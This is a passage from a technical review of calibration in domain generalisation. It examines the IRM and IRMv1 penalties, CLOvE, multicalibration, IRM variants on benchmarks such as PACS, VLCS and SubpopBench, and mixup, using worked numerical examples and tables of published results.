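$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_{\text{inv}}^\top \mu_{\text{inv}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{sp}}^\top \mu_i}{\mathbf{w}_{\text{inv}}^\top \Sigma_{\text{inv}} \mathbf{w}_{\text{inv}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{sp}}^\top \Sigma_i \mathbf{w}_{\text{sp}}}$$

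where $\mathbf{w}_{\text{inv}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{sp}}$ are the weights on the invariant and spurious features, $\Sigma$ is a covariance, and $\mu$ is the mean for one class (the other class has mean $-\mu$). A calibrated classifier needs the same slope in every domain, so each new domain adds an equation that the weights must satisfy. If the spurious weights are zero, the slope can't vary between domains. With enough domains, no other weights satisfy all the equations.

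With too few training domains, a classifier can be calibrated on all of them and still fail on a new one. Suppose a single spurious feature $x$ averages +1 for tumour slides and −1 for normal ones at the first hospital, with variance 1. At the second hospital it averages +2 and −2, with variance 2. If the classes are equally common, the log-odds of tumour are $2x$ at both hospitals, so a classifier that uses only this feature can be perfectly calibrated at both. At a third hospital, where the averages are −1 and +1 with variance 1, the correct log-odds are $-2x$, and the same classifier's confident predictions are mostly wrong.

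Our hospital example and PACS each have three source domains, which is enough for the theorem if there is only one spurious feature. Images probably contain many more. If the spurious features are uncorrelated and have equal variance within each domain, $d + 2$ domains are enough for calibration. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a similar threshold for exact IRM. In a linear model, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier if there are more source domains than spurious features. With fewer domains, it relies on spurious features, and a classifier that uses only those features can have a lower source loss than the best invariant one.

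The assumption that class frequencies are equal across hospitals is important. Suppose a pattern appears on 75% of tumour slides and 25% of normal ones at every hospital. At a hospital where half the slides show tumours, 75% of the slides with the pattern show tumours. At a hospital where a tenth of the slides show tumours, only 25% of those with the pattern do. A classifier that assigns a tumour probability of 0.75 whenever the pattern appears is therefore 50 percentage points too high at the second hospital, even though the pattern is equally common within each class at both.

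The theorem also assumes unlimited data and exact calibration. Wald and colleagues describe their theory more as motivation for their methods than as a full justification, which seems right.

### What the IRMv1 penalty measures

The theory so far concerns exact invariance, but people train with IRMv1. For two classes and logistic loss, let $z$ be the logit, $p$ the probability it gives to class 1, and $y$ the label (0 or 1). The gradient in the penalty is then

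$$\frac{\partial R^e(w z)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} = \mathbb{E}_e\bigl[(p - y)\,z\bigr]$$

Multiplying the logits by $w$ is the same as dividing them by a temperature $T = 1/w$. The loss is convex in $w$, so if a domain's gradient is zero at $w = 1$, then $T = 1$ is the best temperature for that domain. The IRMv1 penalty is therefore zero exactly when $T = 1$ is the best temperature for every source domain. The same is true with more classes, because IRMv1 then multiplies every logit by the same number. In their work on temperature scaling, Guo and colleagues derived the matching condition for a fitted temperature, which is that the average logit of the true class equals the average of the logits weighted by their probabilities. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) also treats fitting the temperature as a convex problem.

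A classifier that is calibrated in every source domain always has a penalty of zero, but a penalty of zero doesn't imply calibration. Suppose a classifier outputs only the logits 1 and 2, equally often, in two domains of equal size:

| Logit | Stated probability | True frequency, domain 1 | True frequency, domain 2 | True frequency, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.531 | 0.931 | 0.731 |
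| 2 | 0.881 | 0.981 | 0.781 | 0.881 |

In domain 1, the classifier's predicted probability is 0.2 too high at logit 1 and 0.1 too low at logit 2. The IRMv1 penalty multiplies each error by its logit and sums the results, giving 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0. In domain 2 the signs are reversed and the sum is again zero. The ECE is 0.15 in both domains, and no single correction could fix both, so the classifier isn't invariant either. It is perfectly calibrated on the pooled data, so neither ERM's usual check nor this penalty would reveal a problem.

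Kamath and colleagues found that training can end up at such a solution. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In one version, shape predicts the label 90% of the time everywhere, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the source domains and 10% in the test domain. They compared ERM and exact IRM with "linear IRM", the limit of IRMv1 as its penalty weight goes to infinity. All three predict the class that goes with the shape, so their accuracy is 90% in every domain and only their confidence differs. Converting their published predictions to probabilities gives these results:

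| | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence when shape and colour agree | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Confidence when they disagree | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| ECE in the test domain | 0.30 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score in the test domain | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

(Kamath and colleagues list 0.28 for ERM's test loss, which is the same quantity as the Brier score here, but their own predictions give 0.30.)

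Linear IRM relies on colour more than ERM does, and its probabilities are worse. In the test domain, shape predicts the correct label only half the time when colour and shape indicate the same label, and 99% of the time when they indicate different labels. ERM and linear IRM are therefore most confident on the inputs where they make the most mistakes. Accuracy alone would show no difference between the three methods.

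Adding source domains would not fix this example, because linear IRM chooses the same solution with any number of extra domains in which colour predicts the label more than 72% of the time. Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these proportions. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, a milder failure than in theory. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, but a developer who chose among the IRMv1 networks by source results would have picked one with a higher test loss than a constant prediction.

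More recently, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also concluded that IRMv1 doesn't reliably produce invariance and can overfit to spurious features.

### Problems that remain with exact invariance

A better penalty wouldn't be enough, because a classifier can be invariant in the source domains and fail elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, when images depend on their features in a nonlinear way, there is a classifier that almost minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the best invariant classifier on source images. In a target domain that is different enough, this classifier behaves like ERM on nearly every image, and if the spurious relations are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. Calibration tests on source data couldn't reliably distinguish it from the best invariant classifier, since the two are nearly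 identical on the source domains.

A network can also satisfy the constraint by recognising which domain an image comes from. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out that invariance only compares domains at feature values that occur in both. They built a version of Colored MNIST in which 90% of images in one source domain belong to class 1, compared with 10% in the other, and colour partly reveals the domain. A network that identified the domain perfectly could assign class 1 a probability of 0.9 for every image from the first and 0.1 for every image from the second. It would be calibrated in both domains and 90% accurate, whereas classifying by shape is only 75% accurate.

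In the test domain the classes are equally common. If the network treated every test image as coming from the first source domain, it would assign a confidence of 0.9 and be right half the time. When colour was strongly related to the domain and the label, IRM's test accuracy fell sharply. Adding a penalty that makes the features of each class overlap across domains improved accuracy significantly. Calibrating the classifier in every source domain wouldn't help, because the network that recognises domains is already calibrated in each of them.

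Even a classifier that is calibrated in every domain can be a poor choice. Kamath and colleagues constructed two such classifiers, each using a different feature. Exact IRM selects the one with the lower source loss, which can have the higher loss in unseen domains. Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated, but the refinement term of their Brier score changes from domain to domain. Kamath and colleagues also found that small sampling errors can leave no useful classifier that satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. In their example with three source domains, tiny changes to the frequencies left linear IRM with a constant prediction.

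Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that exact IRM minimises the loss in the worst possible domain, without assuming linear or Gaussian data. The proof covers cross-entropy loss, so it applies to predicted probabilities as well as decisions. But it assumes that every relation that is invariant across the source domains is also invariant across all others, which a developer can't check. It also requires the source data to cover every value of the invariant features, and it doesn't apply to IRMv1.

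Kamath and colleagues studied when invariance across source domains extends to unseen ones. If domains differ in some quantity, such as a scanner setting, and the probabilities are an analytic function of it (one whose values on a small interval determine it everywhere), then almost any two source domains are enough for exact IRM, provided there are finitely many possible inputs. Continuous change alone isn't enough, because the relation between features and label may change direction outside the range in the source data. Colored MNIST is a favourable test for invariance methods because its probabilities are a linear function of the colour's strength, which is one of the simplest analytic functions.

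### Calibrating in every source domain

The IRMv1 penalty misses much of what invariance requires, so Wald and colleagues propose three ways to improve calibration in the source domains directly.

To select a model, the developer recalibrates each candidate on source data, discards those below a chosen source accuracy, and picks the one with the lowest average ECE across the source domains. Wald and colleagues trained 100 Colored MNIST models with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE, their own training method. The correlation between average source ECE and test accuracy was −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. Choosing by source accuracy alone gave a model with 85.4% source accuracy and 11.0% test accuracy. Choosing by ECE, with a source accuracy threshold below 75%, gave a model with 65.0% test accuracy. Test accuracy dropped steeply when they set the threshold above 75%, the accuracy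 of the best invariant model, which a developer wouldn't know with real data.

**Robust isotonic regression.** Wald and colleagues fit the never-decreasing function $q$ of isotonic regression by minimising the squared error in the worst source domain:

$$\min_{q}\ \max_{e}\ \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e}\bigl(q(f_{e,i}) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where $f_{e,i}$ is the classifier's output for image $i$ in domain $e$. They compare this with ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled source data. Unlike temperature scaling, both can change the predicted class, by moving a probability across one half.

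**CLOvE.** Calibration Loss Over Environments adds a calibration penalty for each source domain to the training loss. For $m$ images from one domain, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - r_i)(c_j - r_j)\,k(r_i, r_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the confidence on image $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if not, and $k$ is larger for pairs with similar confidence. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only for a calibrated classifier. In the two-bit problem that defeats linear IRM, the only solutions that CLOvE leaves are the invariant classifier and a constant one.

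With the settings Wald and colleagues use, $k$ is quite flat. It equals 1 for two predictions with the same confidence and falls only to 0.54 for confidences of 0.5 and 1.0. Overconfidence at one level can therefore cancel much of the underconfidence at another. In the example with logits 1 and 2, the penalty would be above zero, but only about a seventh of what it would be if both errors had the same sign.

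Wald and colleagues applied these methods to classifiers they had already trained on WILDS. For CLOvE, they trained a small network on top of the classifier's features. The results are test accuracies in percent for the worst region on FMoW, the new hospital on Camelyon17, and the average over groups on CivilComments.

| Dataset and first training method | Original | Pooled isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
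|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ERM | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17, ERM | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, ERM | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| CivilComments, IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

CLOvE improves on the original classifier in every row, but it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from calibrating each domain separately. Pooled isotonic regression, which ignores the domains, achieves about half of CLOvE's gain over ERM on Camelyon17 and four-fifths on CivilComments. It achieves very little of the gain on FMoW, so the evidence for the multi-domain methods is strongest there.

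CLOvE also trained its extra layers on validation images that the original classifier hadn't trained on. The tables don't include a version with the same layers trained on the same images without the calibration penalty, so the extra data and layers may explain part of the gain. The differences on Camelyon17 are also uncertain, because the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy over four runs was 14.4 points, larger than CLOvE's 9.1-point gain.

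The larger limitation for our question is that these results all measure accuracy. On Camelyon17, Wald and colleagues found that classifiers with lower ECE at the source hospitals tended to be more accurate at the new one. They don't report ECE at the new hospital, so the pathologist still wouldn't know whether to trust a stated confidence of 90%.

Their most direct evidence on probabilities is the test NLL on Colored MNIST. In a version where colour is the stable feature and shape the spurious one, most CLOvE models came close to the NLL of the best invariant classifier. IRMv1's results were more scattered, and its model with the lowest training objective was close to the bad solution that Kamath and colleagues had predicted. On the original Colored MNIST, both methods produced some models close to the best invariant one, but IRMv1 produced more. Wald and colleagues say this may be because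 they hadn't tuned the search ranges for CLOvE.

### Multicalibration

Later theory connects these ideas to multicalibration, which requires a classifier to be calibrated on many overlapping groups of inputs at once. The idea comes from work on fairness, where the groups might be patients of different ages and sexes. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition as

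$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,h(X) \mid f(X)\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in a chosen family } \mathcal{H}$$

If $h$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires calibration within the group. But $h$ can also be a set of weights. Under covariate shift, the source and target contain different proportions of each kind of image, but each kind has the same chance of showing a tumour in both. If $h$ is the ratio of the target density to the source density, weighting source images by $h$ turns source averages into target averages, so the condition means that the classifier is calibrated on the target. Wu and colleagues credit this result to Kim and colleagues.

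Spurious features break the assumption, because the relation between image and label also changes. Wu and colleagues therefore let $h$ depend on both the image and the label. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains the density ratio of each source domain to the pooled source data, multicalibration is equivalent to invariance across those domains. Wald and colleagues had proved this for exact calibration. Wu and colleagues also cover approximate calibration, which is all that can be achieved with real data, and show that a small calibration error limits how far a classifier can be from invariant.

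Under the theory, a guarantee could cover the fourth hospital only if $\mathcal{H}$ included the density ratio for that hospital, and in DG the developer has no data from which to estimate it. A larger $\mathcal{H}$ would cover more possible hospitals, but fewer classifiers would satisfy the condition. If $h$ can be the label itself, only a classifier that predicts every label perfectly satisfies it. In general, a larger $\mathcal{H}$ forces the classifier to give up more features and so lose some accuracy.

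Wu and colleagues turned the theory into a training method, MC-PseudoLabel, and tested it on regression tasks. When they chose models by source performance, its error in predicting incomes was 0.428, compared with 0.455 for CLOvE, 0.466 for IRM and 0.487 for ERM. On PovertyMap, a WILDS dataset for estimating wealth from satellite images, the lower of the urban and rural correlations between predicted and true values was 0.50 for MC-PseudoLabel, 0.48 for ERM, 0.46 for CLOvE and 0.38 for IRM. The standard errors are between 0.06 and 0.09, so only IRM's result stands out. CLOvE reached 0.51 when they used target data to choose the model, which suggests that the right weight for its calibration penalty depends on the target. These tests measured prediction error and correlation, so they don't show whether either method is better calibrated in new domains.

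## What experiments with invariance training found

On WILDS, Wald and colleagues reported accuracy in new domains but not calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured calibration directly. They compared ERM with IRMv1 and four later variants of IRM, each of which changes the objective in its own way:

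- IRMv1 adds a penalty that is zero when the current temperature is already the best one for every source domain.
- Information-bottleneck IRM (IB-IRM) adds a second penalty to IRMv1, on the variance of the features, so that the network keeps less information about each image.
- Pareto IRM (PAIR) treats the average loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the VREx penalty as three separate goals. It looks for a solution in which none can improve without another getting worse.
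- IRM Game trains one classifier per source domain on shared features and predicts with the average of these classifiers.
- Bayesian IRM (BIRM) averages the IRMv1 penalty over five random draws of the network's parameters, to reduce overfitting when data are scarce.

### Five versions of IRM against ERM

Yoshida and Naganuma used four datasets with one target domain each. They chose hyperparameters by test accuracy on Colored MNIST and by source accuracy on the other three, where the targets were upright digits (Rotated MNIST), art paintings (PACS) and one of four photograph collections (VLCS). On these three, they also stopped training once accuracy on source validation images reached a threshold, so that all methods would have similar target accuracy. This precaution is sensible because ECE depends on accuracy.

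These are the averages over three random seeds. Each cell gives ECE on the target in percentage points, followed by target accuracy in percent.

| | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | PAIR | IRM Game | BIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 5.0 (88.3) | 5.7 (89.7) | 2.4 (85.4) | 9.6 (82.7) | 6.7 (87.8) | 4.5 (87.6) |
| PACS | 13.1 (73.8) | 13.0 (76.9) | 12.0 (75.5) | 7.0 (76.0) | 12.2 (72.7) | 18.6 (67.2) |
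| VLCS | 12.6 (70.0) | 22.8 (67.7) | 8.0 (69.5) | 17.8 (67.9) | 8.8 (69.5) | 9.9 (70.2) |
| Average | 10.2 (77.4) | 13.8 (78.1) | 7.5 (76.8) | 11.5 (75.5) | 9.2 (76.7) | 11.0 (75.0) |
| Average NLL | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

IB-IRM has the lowest average ECE, about 2.8 points below ERM, but its accuracy is 0.6 points lower. IRMv1 has slightly higher average accuracy than ERM, but its average ECE is 3.6 points higher. Nearly all of that increase in ECE comes from VLCS.

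IB-IRM also has the best NLL on average, but not on every dataset. On Rotated MNIST, ERM is more accurate and has the better NLL (0.41 versus 0.48), even though its ECE is twice as high. Someone choosing between two such classifiers would have good reason to choose ERM and recalibrate it.

The results for adaptive calibration error are similar, with averages of 7.4 for IB-IRM and 10.1 for ERM. They add little evidence, because they're almost identical to the ECE results on every dataset. The formula in the paper averages over all classes, which should give much smaller values than ECE when there are five to ten classes. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore probably scored only the predicted class, using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

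They also report a second set of results for the same methods and datasets, which shows that some of these comparisons are unstable. The average ECEs of IB-IRM (7.4) and ERM (9.9) hardly change. But IRMv1's ECE on VLCS is 11.9 instead of 22.8, which makes its average slightly lower than ERM's. On PACS, PAIR's ECE is 12.5 instead of 7.0, and ERM has the lowest ECE of all six methods. IB-IRM beats ERM on Rotated MNIST and VLCS in both sets, but neither is clearly better on PACS.

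Because training stops at a threshold of source accuracy, the comparison can't show how much source accuracy IB-IRM would lose if every method trained to the end. On Colored MNIST, higher test accuracy clearly came with lower source accuracy for all the IRM variants, as expected when source accuracy depends on colour.

Early stopping may also have lowered ERM's accuracy. ERM reached only 73.8% on art paintings, while Yu and colleagues got 86.1% on the same target by fine-tuning a ResNet-50. The training settings differ in other ways too, but IB-IRM might not keep its advantage over a properly trained ERM model.

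### Is IB-IRM invariant or just less confident?

If every bin is overconfident, mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On VLCS, this implies a mean confidence of about 82.6% for ERM and 77.5% for IB-IRM, though the two are almost equally accurate. On Rotated MNIST, IB-IRM's accuracy is 2.9 points lower than ERM's and its implied confidence is 5.5 points lower. On both datasets, IB-IRM has the lower ECE because it is less confident. Temperature scaling with a temperature above one might have reduced ERM's confidence and ECE in the same way.

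The variance penalty could lower confidence without making the network more invariant. The last layer computes the logits from the features, so if the features vary less between images, the logits tend to vary less too, and the probabilities become less extreme. This would happen even if the remaining features were spurious.

One could test which explanation is right by adding the variance penalty to ERM without the IRMv1 penalty, and by giving plain ERM a temperature fitted on source data. The tables include neither version. Yoshida and Naganuma did vary the weight of the variance penalty on Colored MNIST, and found that a larger weight improved both accuracy and ECE on the target. The gain in accuracy suggests that the network relied less on colour, since lowering confidence alone wouldn't change its predictions. However, they kept the IRMv1 penalty's weight at 10,000 throughout, so this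 doesn't show what the variance penalty does alone.

Strengthening the IRMv1 penalty on Rotated MNIST lowered target ECE but also sharply reduced accuracy. A network can satisfy the penalty by making uninformative predictions, so low ECE at a high penalty weight indicates success only if accuracy holds up.

### Why equal ECE doesn't prove invariance

Yoshida and Naganuma also use ECE to judge whether a network is invariant. Since an invariant classifier needn't be calibrated, they check whether ECE is the same across domains.

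If a classifier is invariant, the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin should be the same in every domain. They assume that networks are overconfident in every bin, so the gaps are all positive, and conclude that invariance is approximately the same as having equal ECE in every domain.

The last step doesn't follow, because ECE is an average over bins. Two domains can have the same average with different gaps in each bin, and different averages with the same gaps. Suppose a classifier states a confidence of either 0.7 or 0.9:

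| | Predictions at 0.7 | Correct at 0.7 | Correct at 0.9 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 50% | 50% | 88% | 69% | 0.11 |
| Domain 2 | 50% | 68% | 70% | 69% | 0.11 |
| Domain 3 | 90% | 50% | 88% | 54% | 0.18 |

Domains 1 and 2 have the same ECE and the same accuracy, but the classifier isn't invariant across them. A confidence of 0.9 is nearly right in domain 1 and 20 points too high in domain 2. The example satisfies the assumption, because the classifier is overconfident in both bins of both domains, but the conclusion is still false.

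The classifier is perfectly invariant between domains 1 and 3, because each confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy in both. But domain 3 has more of the difficult images to which the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.7, so its ECE is higher. A test of invariance based on equal ECE would wrongly pass the first pair of domains and wrongly fail this one.

Equal ECE means even less if the assumption of overconfidence fails. A classifier that is 10 points overconfident in one domain and 10 points underconfident in another has an ECE of 0.10 in both. Most of Koyun's pathology classifiers were underconfident, so the assumption can fail in practice. Chance also raises ECE more in domains with fewer samples.

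Yoshida and Naganuma also treat invariance and calibration as equivalent in practice, because networks in their plots with similar ECE on source and target were usually well calibrated on both. But this pattern could appear whether or not a network had learned invariant features. Networks are often fairly well calibrated on the domains they trained on, and if source ECE is only two points, any network with a similar target ECE is well calibrated on both.

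They also compared pictures of the features that small networks learned on Rotated MNIST. The classes were arranged more similarly across source and target images with IB-IRM than with IRMv1. This fits their interpretation, but it's a visual judgement on one dataset.

Even taken at face value, the variance of ECE across domains doesn't show IB-IRM to be the best method. The paper describes IB-IRM's variance as the smallest, but IRM Game's was slightly smaller when averaged over the three datasets (9.22 against 9.36). IRM Game's target ECE was still 1.8 points higher than IB-IRM's.

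Comparing the domains bin by bin would be better. In the example, the share of correct predictions at both confidence levels differs by 18 points between domains 1 and 2 but is the same in domains 1 and 3. Arjovsky and colleagues made a similar comparison when they plotted label frequency against the logit for each domain of Colored MNIST.

### Twelve datasets with known groups

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a much larger set of results from SubpopBench, a benchmark they built to study subpopulation shift. They tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings and reran the best with three seeds.

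A group in these datasets is usually a combination of a class and another attribute. In Waterbirds, for example, the classes are landbirds and waterbirds, and the attribute is the background (land or water). Besides IRM and GroupDRO, the invariance methods include MMD, which makes the distribution of features similar across groups. CORAL is in the list of algorithms but not in the results tables.

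The next table shows results when methods can use group labels in training. Each cell gives ECE in percentage points, then worst-group accuracy in percent. Yang and colleagues selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the table shows what each method can achieve, not what a developer without test labels would get.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | MMD | GroupDRO | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
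| Waterbirds | 12.9 (69.1) | 9.5 (74.5) | 6.4 (83.9) | 9.1 (78.6) | 7.0 (78.2) |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 3.3 (62.6) | 3.4 (63.0) | 3.6 (24.4) | 8.0 (89.0) | 2.5 (57.8) |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 6.3 (82.6) | 5.3 (83.0) | 3.2 (85.9) | 3.2 (85.6) | 2.3 (81.0) |
| ImageNetBG (new backgrounds) | 5.8 (81.0) | 5.2 (81.3) | 5.8 (80.8) | 4.3 (78.2) | 3.3 (82.4) |
| NICO++ | 10.4 (37.6) | 7.0 (40.0) | 9.2 (40.7) | 8.7 (37.8) | 2.5 (42.7) |
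| Living17 (new subclasses) | 53.5 (8.7) | 53.5 (8.7) | 48.4 (8.3) | 55.8 (9.7) | 34.6 (9.3) |
| CivilComments | 8.1 (63.7) | 7.4 (63.2) | 5.0 (54.5) | 12.2 (70.6) | 8.4 (66.1) |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 8.1 (66.8) | 11.2 (63.6) | 11.6 (69.1) | 9.8 (76.0) | 9.4 (68.5) |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 3.4 (68.9) | 3.4 (67.7) | 8.8 (68.0) | 4.7 (74.4) | 3.6 (68.1) |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 8.6 (50.2) | 4.4 (34.4) | 8.6 (50.2) | 21.1 (74.5) | 16.1 (37.4) |
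| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 2.1 (18.7) | 1.9 (22.5) | 1.4 (23.0) | 22.2 (72.6) | 2.0 (22.7) |
| CXRMultisite (X-rays, two hospitals) | 0.3 (0.0) | 47.3 (8.8) | 15.4 (12.8) | 29.3 (19.3) | 0.3 (0.0) |

IRM has lower ECE than ERM on seven datasets, higher ECE on three, and the same ECE on two, though several of these differences are tiny. MMD has lower ECE than ERM on six datasets, higher ECE on four, and the same ECE on two. On CheXpert, MMD's results match ERM's in every column of the published table, so they may be ERM's results repeated. Mixup has lower ECE than ERM on seven datasets, with large differences on NICO++ and Living17.

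On Waterbirds, higher accuracy can explain the whole improvement in ECE over ERM for MMD, IRM and GroupDRO. MMD raised average accuracy by 8.9 points, from 84.1% to 93.0%, but lowered ECE by only 6.5 points. If every bin is overconfident, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so MMD's mean confidence rose by 2.4 points. Under the same assumption, mean confidence also rose for IRM and GroupDRO.

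NICO++ provides better evidence for IRM. IRM's average accuracy was almost the same as ERM's (84.4% against 84.5%), but its ECE was 3.4 points lower. NICO++ is closer to DG than most of the other datasets because some combinations of class and background never occur in training. But this is one dataset with three seeds, and mixup reduced ECE much further at almost the same accuracy.

### When the worst group improves and calibration gets worse

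GroupDRO had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on 11 of the 12 datasets, but worse ECE on eight of those 11. The largest conflicts between accuracy and calibration were in medical data. On MIMICNotes, where models predict in-hospital death from a patient's notes, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.7% to 72.6% while ECE rose from 2.1 to 22.2.

The likely reason is that GroupDRO changes how common the classes appear. About a tenth of the patients in MIMICNotes died. ERM can do well on average by predicting survival for nearly everyone, which is wrong for almost all who die. GroupDRO gives these patients more weight. If training gave both classes equal total weight, it would multiply the predicted odds of death by nine, so the model would predict a 50% risk for a patient whose actual risk is 10%.

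Other methods that rebalance the classes also give a higher ECE. On MIMICNotes, resampling the data to balance the two classes gave an ECE of 18.8. On CheXpert, resampling gave 20.1 and GroupDRO 21.1, with nearly the same worst-group accuracy. The higher ECE therefore seems to come from the rebalancing rather than anything specific to GroupDRO.

GroupDRO also ranked the patients in MIMICNotes by risk almost as well as ERM did, with an AUROC for death of 85.0 against 85.3. Since the ranking was nearly intact, lowering every patient's odds might restore much of the calibration, but temperature scaling can't do that.

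IRM showed the reverse conflict on CheXpert. It cut ECE from 8.6 to 4.4 and raised average accuracy by 2.9 points, but worst-group accuracy fell from 50.2% to 34.4%. Similarly, MMD's ECE on CivilComments was 3.1 points lower than ERM's, but its worst-group accuracy was 9.2 points lower. Each of these results also comes from three seeds.

Yang and colleagues report that ECE and worst-group accuracy are negatively correlated, and call this a fundamental trade-off. But lower ECE is better, so a negative correlation would mean that the two improve together. In their results tables, the rank correlation across the 19 algorithms with published averages is −0.63 on Waterbirds, where methods with higher worst-group accuracy tend to be better calibrated, and +0.44 on CelebA, where they tend to be worse calibrated.

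ECE over the whole test set is also a poor measure of calibration in a small group. In CXRMultisite, fewer than 2% of the patients have pneumonia. ERM predicts that nobody does, so it is 98.3% accurate and has an ECE of 0.3, but it is wrong on every patient in its worst group. Choosing models by the lowest validation ECE gave the worst result of the 14 selection rules that Yang and colleagues tried. On average, worst-group accuracy was 17.9 points lower than with the best possible choice.

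IRM's ECE of 47.3 on CXRMultisite is about what a model would get by giving every patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. The dataset's designers made the hospital a spurious feature, with 90% of the pneumonia patients from one hospital and 90% of the healthy ones from the other. IRM is meant to solve this kind of problem, but its worst-group accuracy was only 8.8%.

These medical results show how the methods perform on groups of patients that were already in the training data, so they don't answer the question about the fourth hospital. CXRMultisite includes patients from both of its hospitals in training, and each of the other three medical datasets comes from a single hospital system.

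### Newer methods and missing comparisons

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) modifies the IRMv1 penalty to try to keep it from overfitting to the source domains. It reports lower average ECE and adaptive calibration error across four datasets for every IRM variant it modified, and attributes the improvement to the new penalty reducing overconfidence.

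An average over these four datasets is hard to interpret, however, because two of them contribute about three-quarters of ERM's average. ERM's adaptive error was 57.8 and 54.5 on those two, and 12.3 and 22.0 on the others, so a method could greatly reduce the average error while doing worse on the other two. Improving on the original IRM variants also doesn't necessarily mean improving on ERM, since Yoshida and Naganuma found that several of those variants were worse calibrated than ERM.

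The largest gap in the evidence concerns CORAL, which had the highest average accuracy in DomainBed but is missing from both sets of ECE results above. The small comparison between VREx and ERM described earlier gave mixed results.

Liu and colleagues have already trained the models needed for a better comparison. Their 540 runs include CORAL and VREx, with nine runs for each algorithm on each target domain. Their main results average over the algorithms because they were comparing ways to select a checkpoint. Researchers could test CORAL and GroupDRO against ERM on unseen domains by splitting the same results by algorithm and matching the models for accuracy.

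## Training with mixup

Mixup changes the training data rather than adding a penalty to the loss, as invariance training does. It takes a few lines of code and works without domain labels, but on DomainBed it was only about as accurate as ERM. Its softer labels might reduce overconfidence.

### How mixup works

For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, mixup picks a second image $x_j$ at random, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and averages the images and the labels:

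$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j \qquad\qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label is a list of probabilities with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. If $x_i$ shows a dog, $x_j$ shows a guitar and $\lambda = 0.7$, the network receives a picture of a dog with a faint guitar over it and learns to predict 70% dog and 30% guitar.

The weight is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric around one half. At $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. When $\alpha$ is smaller, one of the two images usually dominates the blend. When $\alpha$ is much larger, most blends contain nearly equal parts of both images.

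When the two images belong to different classes, the largest target probability is the larger of $\lambda$ and $1 - \lambda$. With a uniform weight, this is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, so it averages 0.75. Pairs from the same class keep a target of 1, which makes the softening weaker when there are few classes. These are the averages for several values of $\alpha$, assuming equally common classes:

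| $\alpha$ | Pairs from different classes | All pairs, two classes | All pairs, seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *RegMixup* that $\lambda$ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on an unmixed image with a one-hot label. It learns to give softened probabilities for every input, including the unmixed images it classifies at test time.

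Ordinary mixup picks the second image from the whole training set. DG versions, like the one in DomainBed, pick it from another domain, so a blend might be half photograph and half sketch. With three source domains of equal size, two-thirds of the pairs in ordinary mixup already cross domains. The labels soften by about the same amount in both versions if the classes are equally common in every domain. Mixing across domains might also make the network less sensitive to style, but the calibration studies in this section mixed images only within individual datasets, so they don't test this.

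### The first evidence on calibration

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study how mixup affects calibration. They used five image datasets, including ImageNet, and three collections of text, and found lower calibration error than with ordinary training on nearly all of them. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet:

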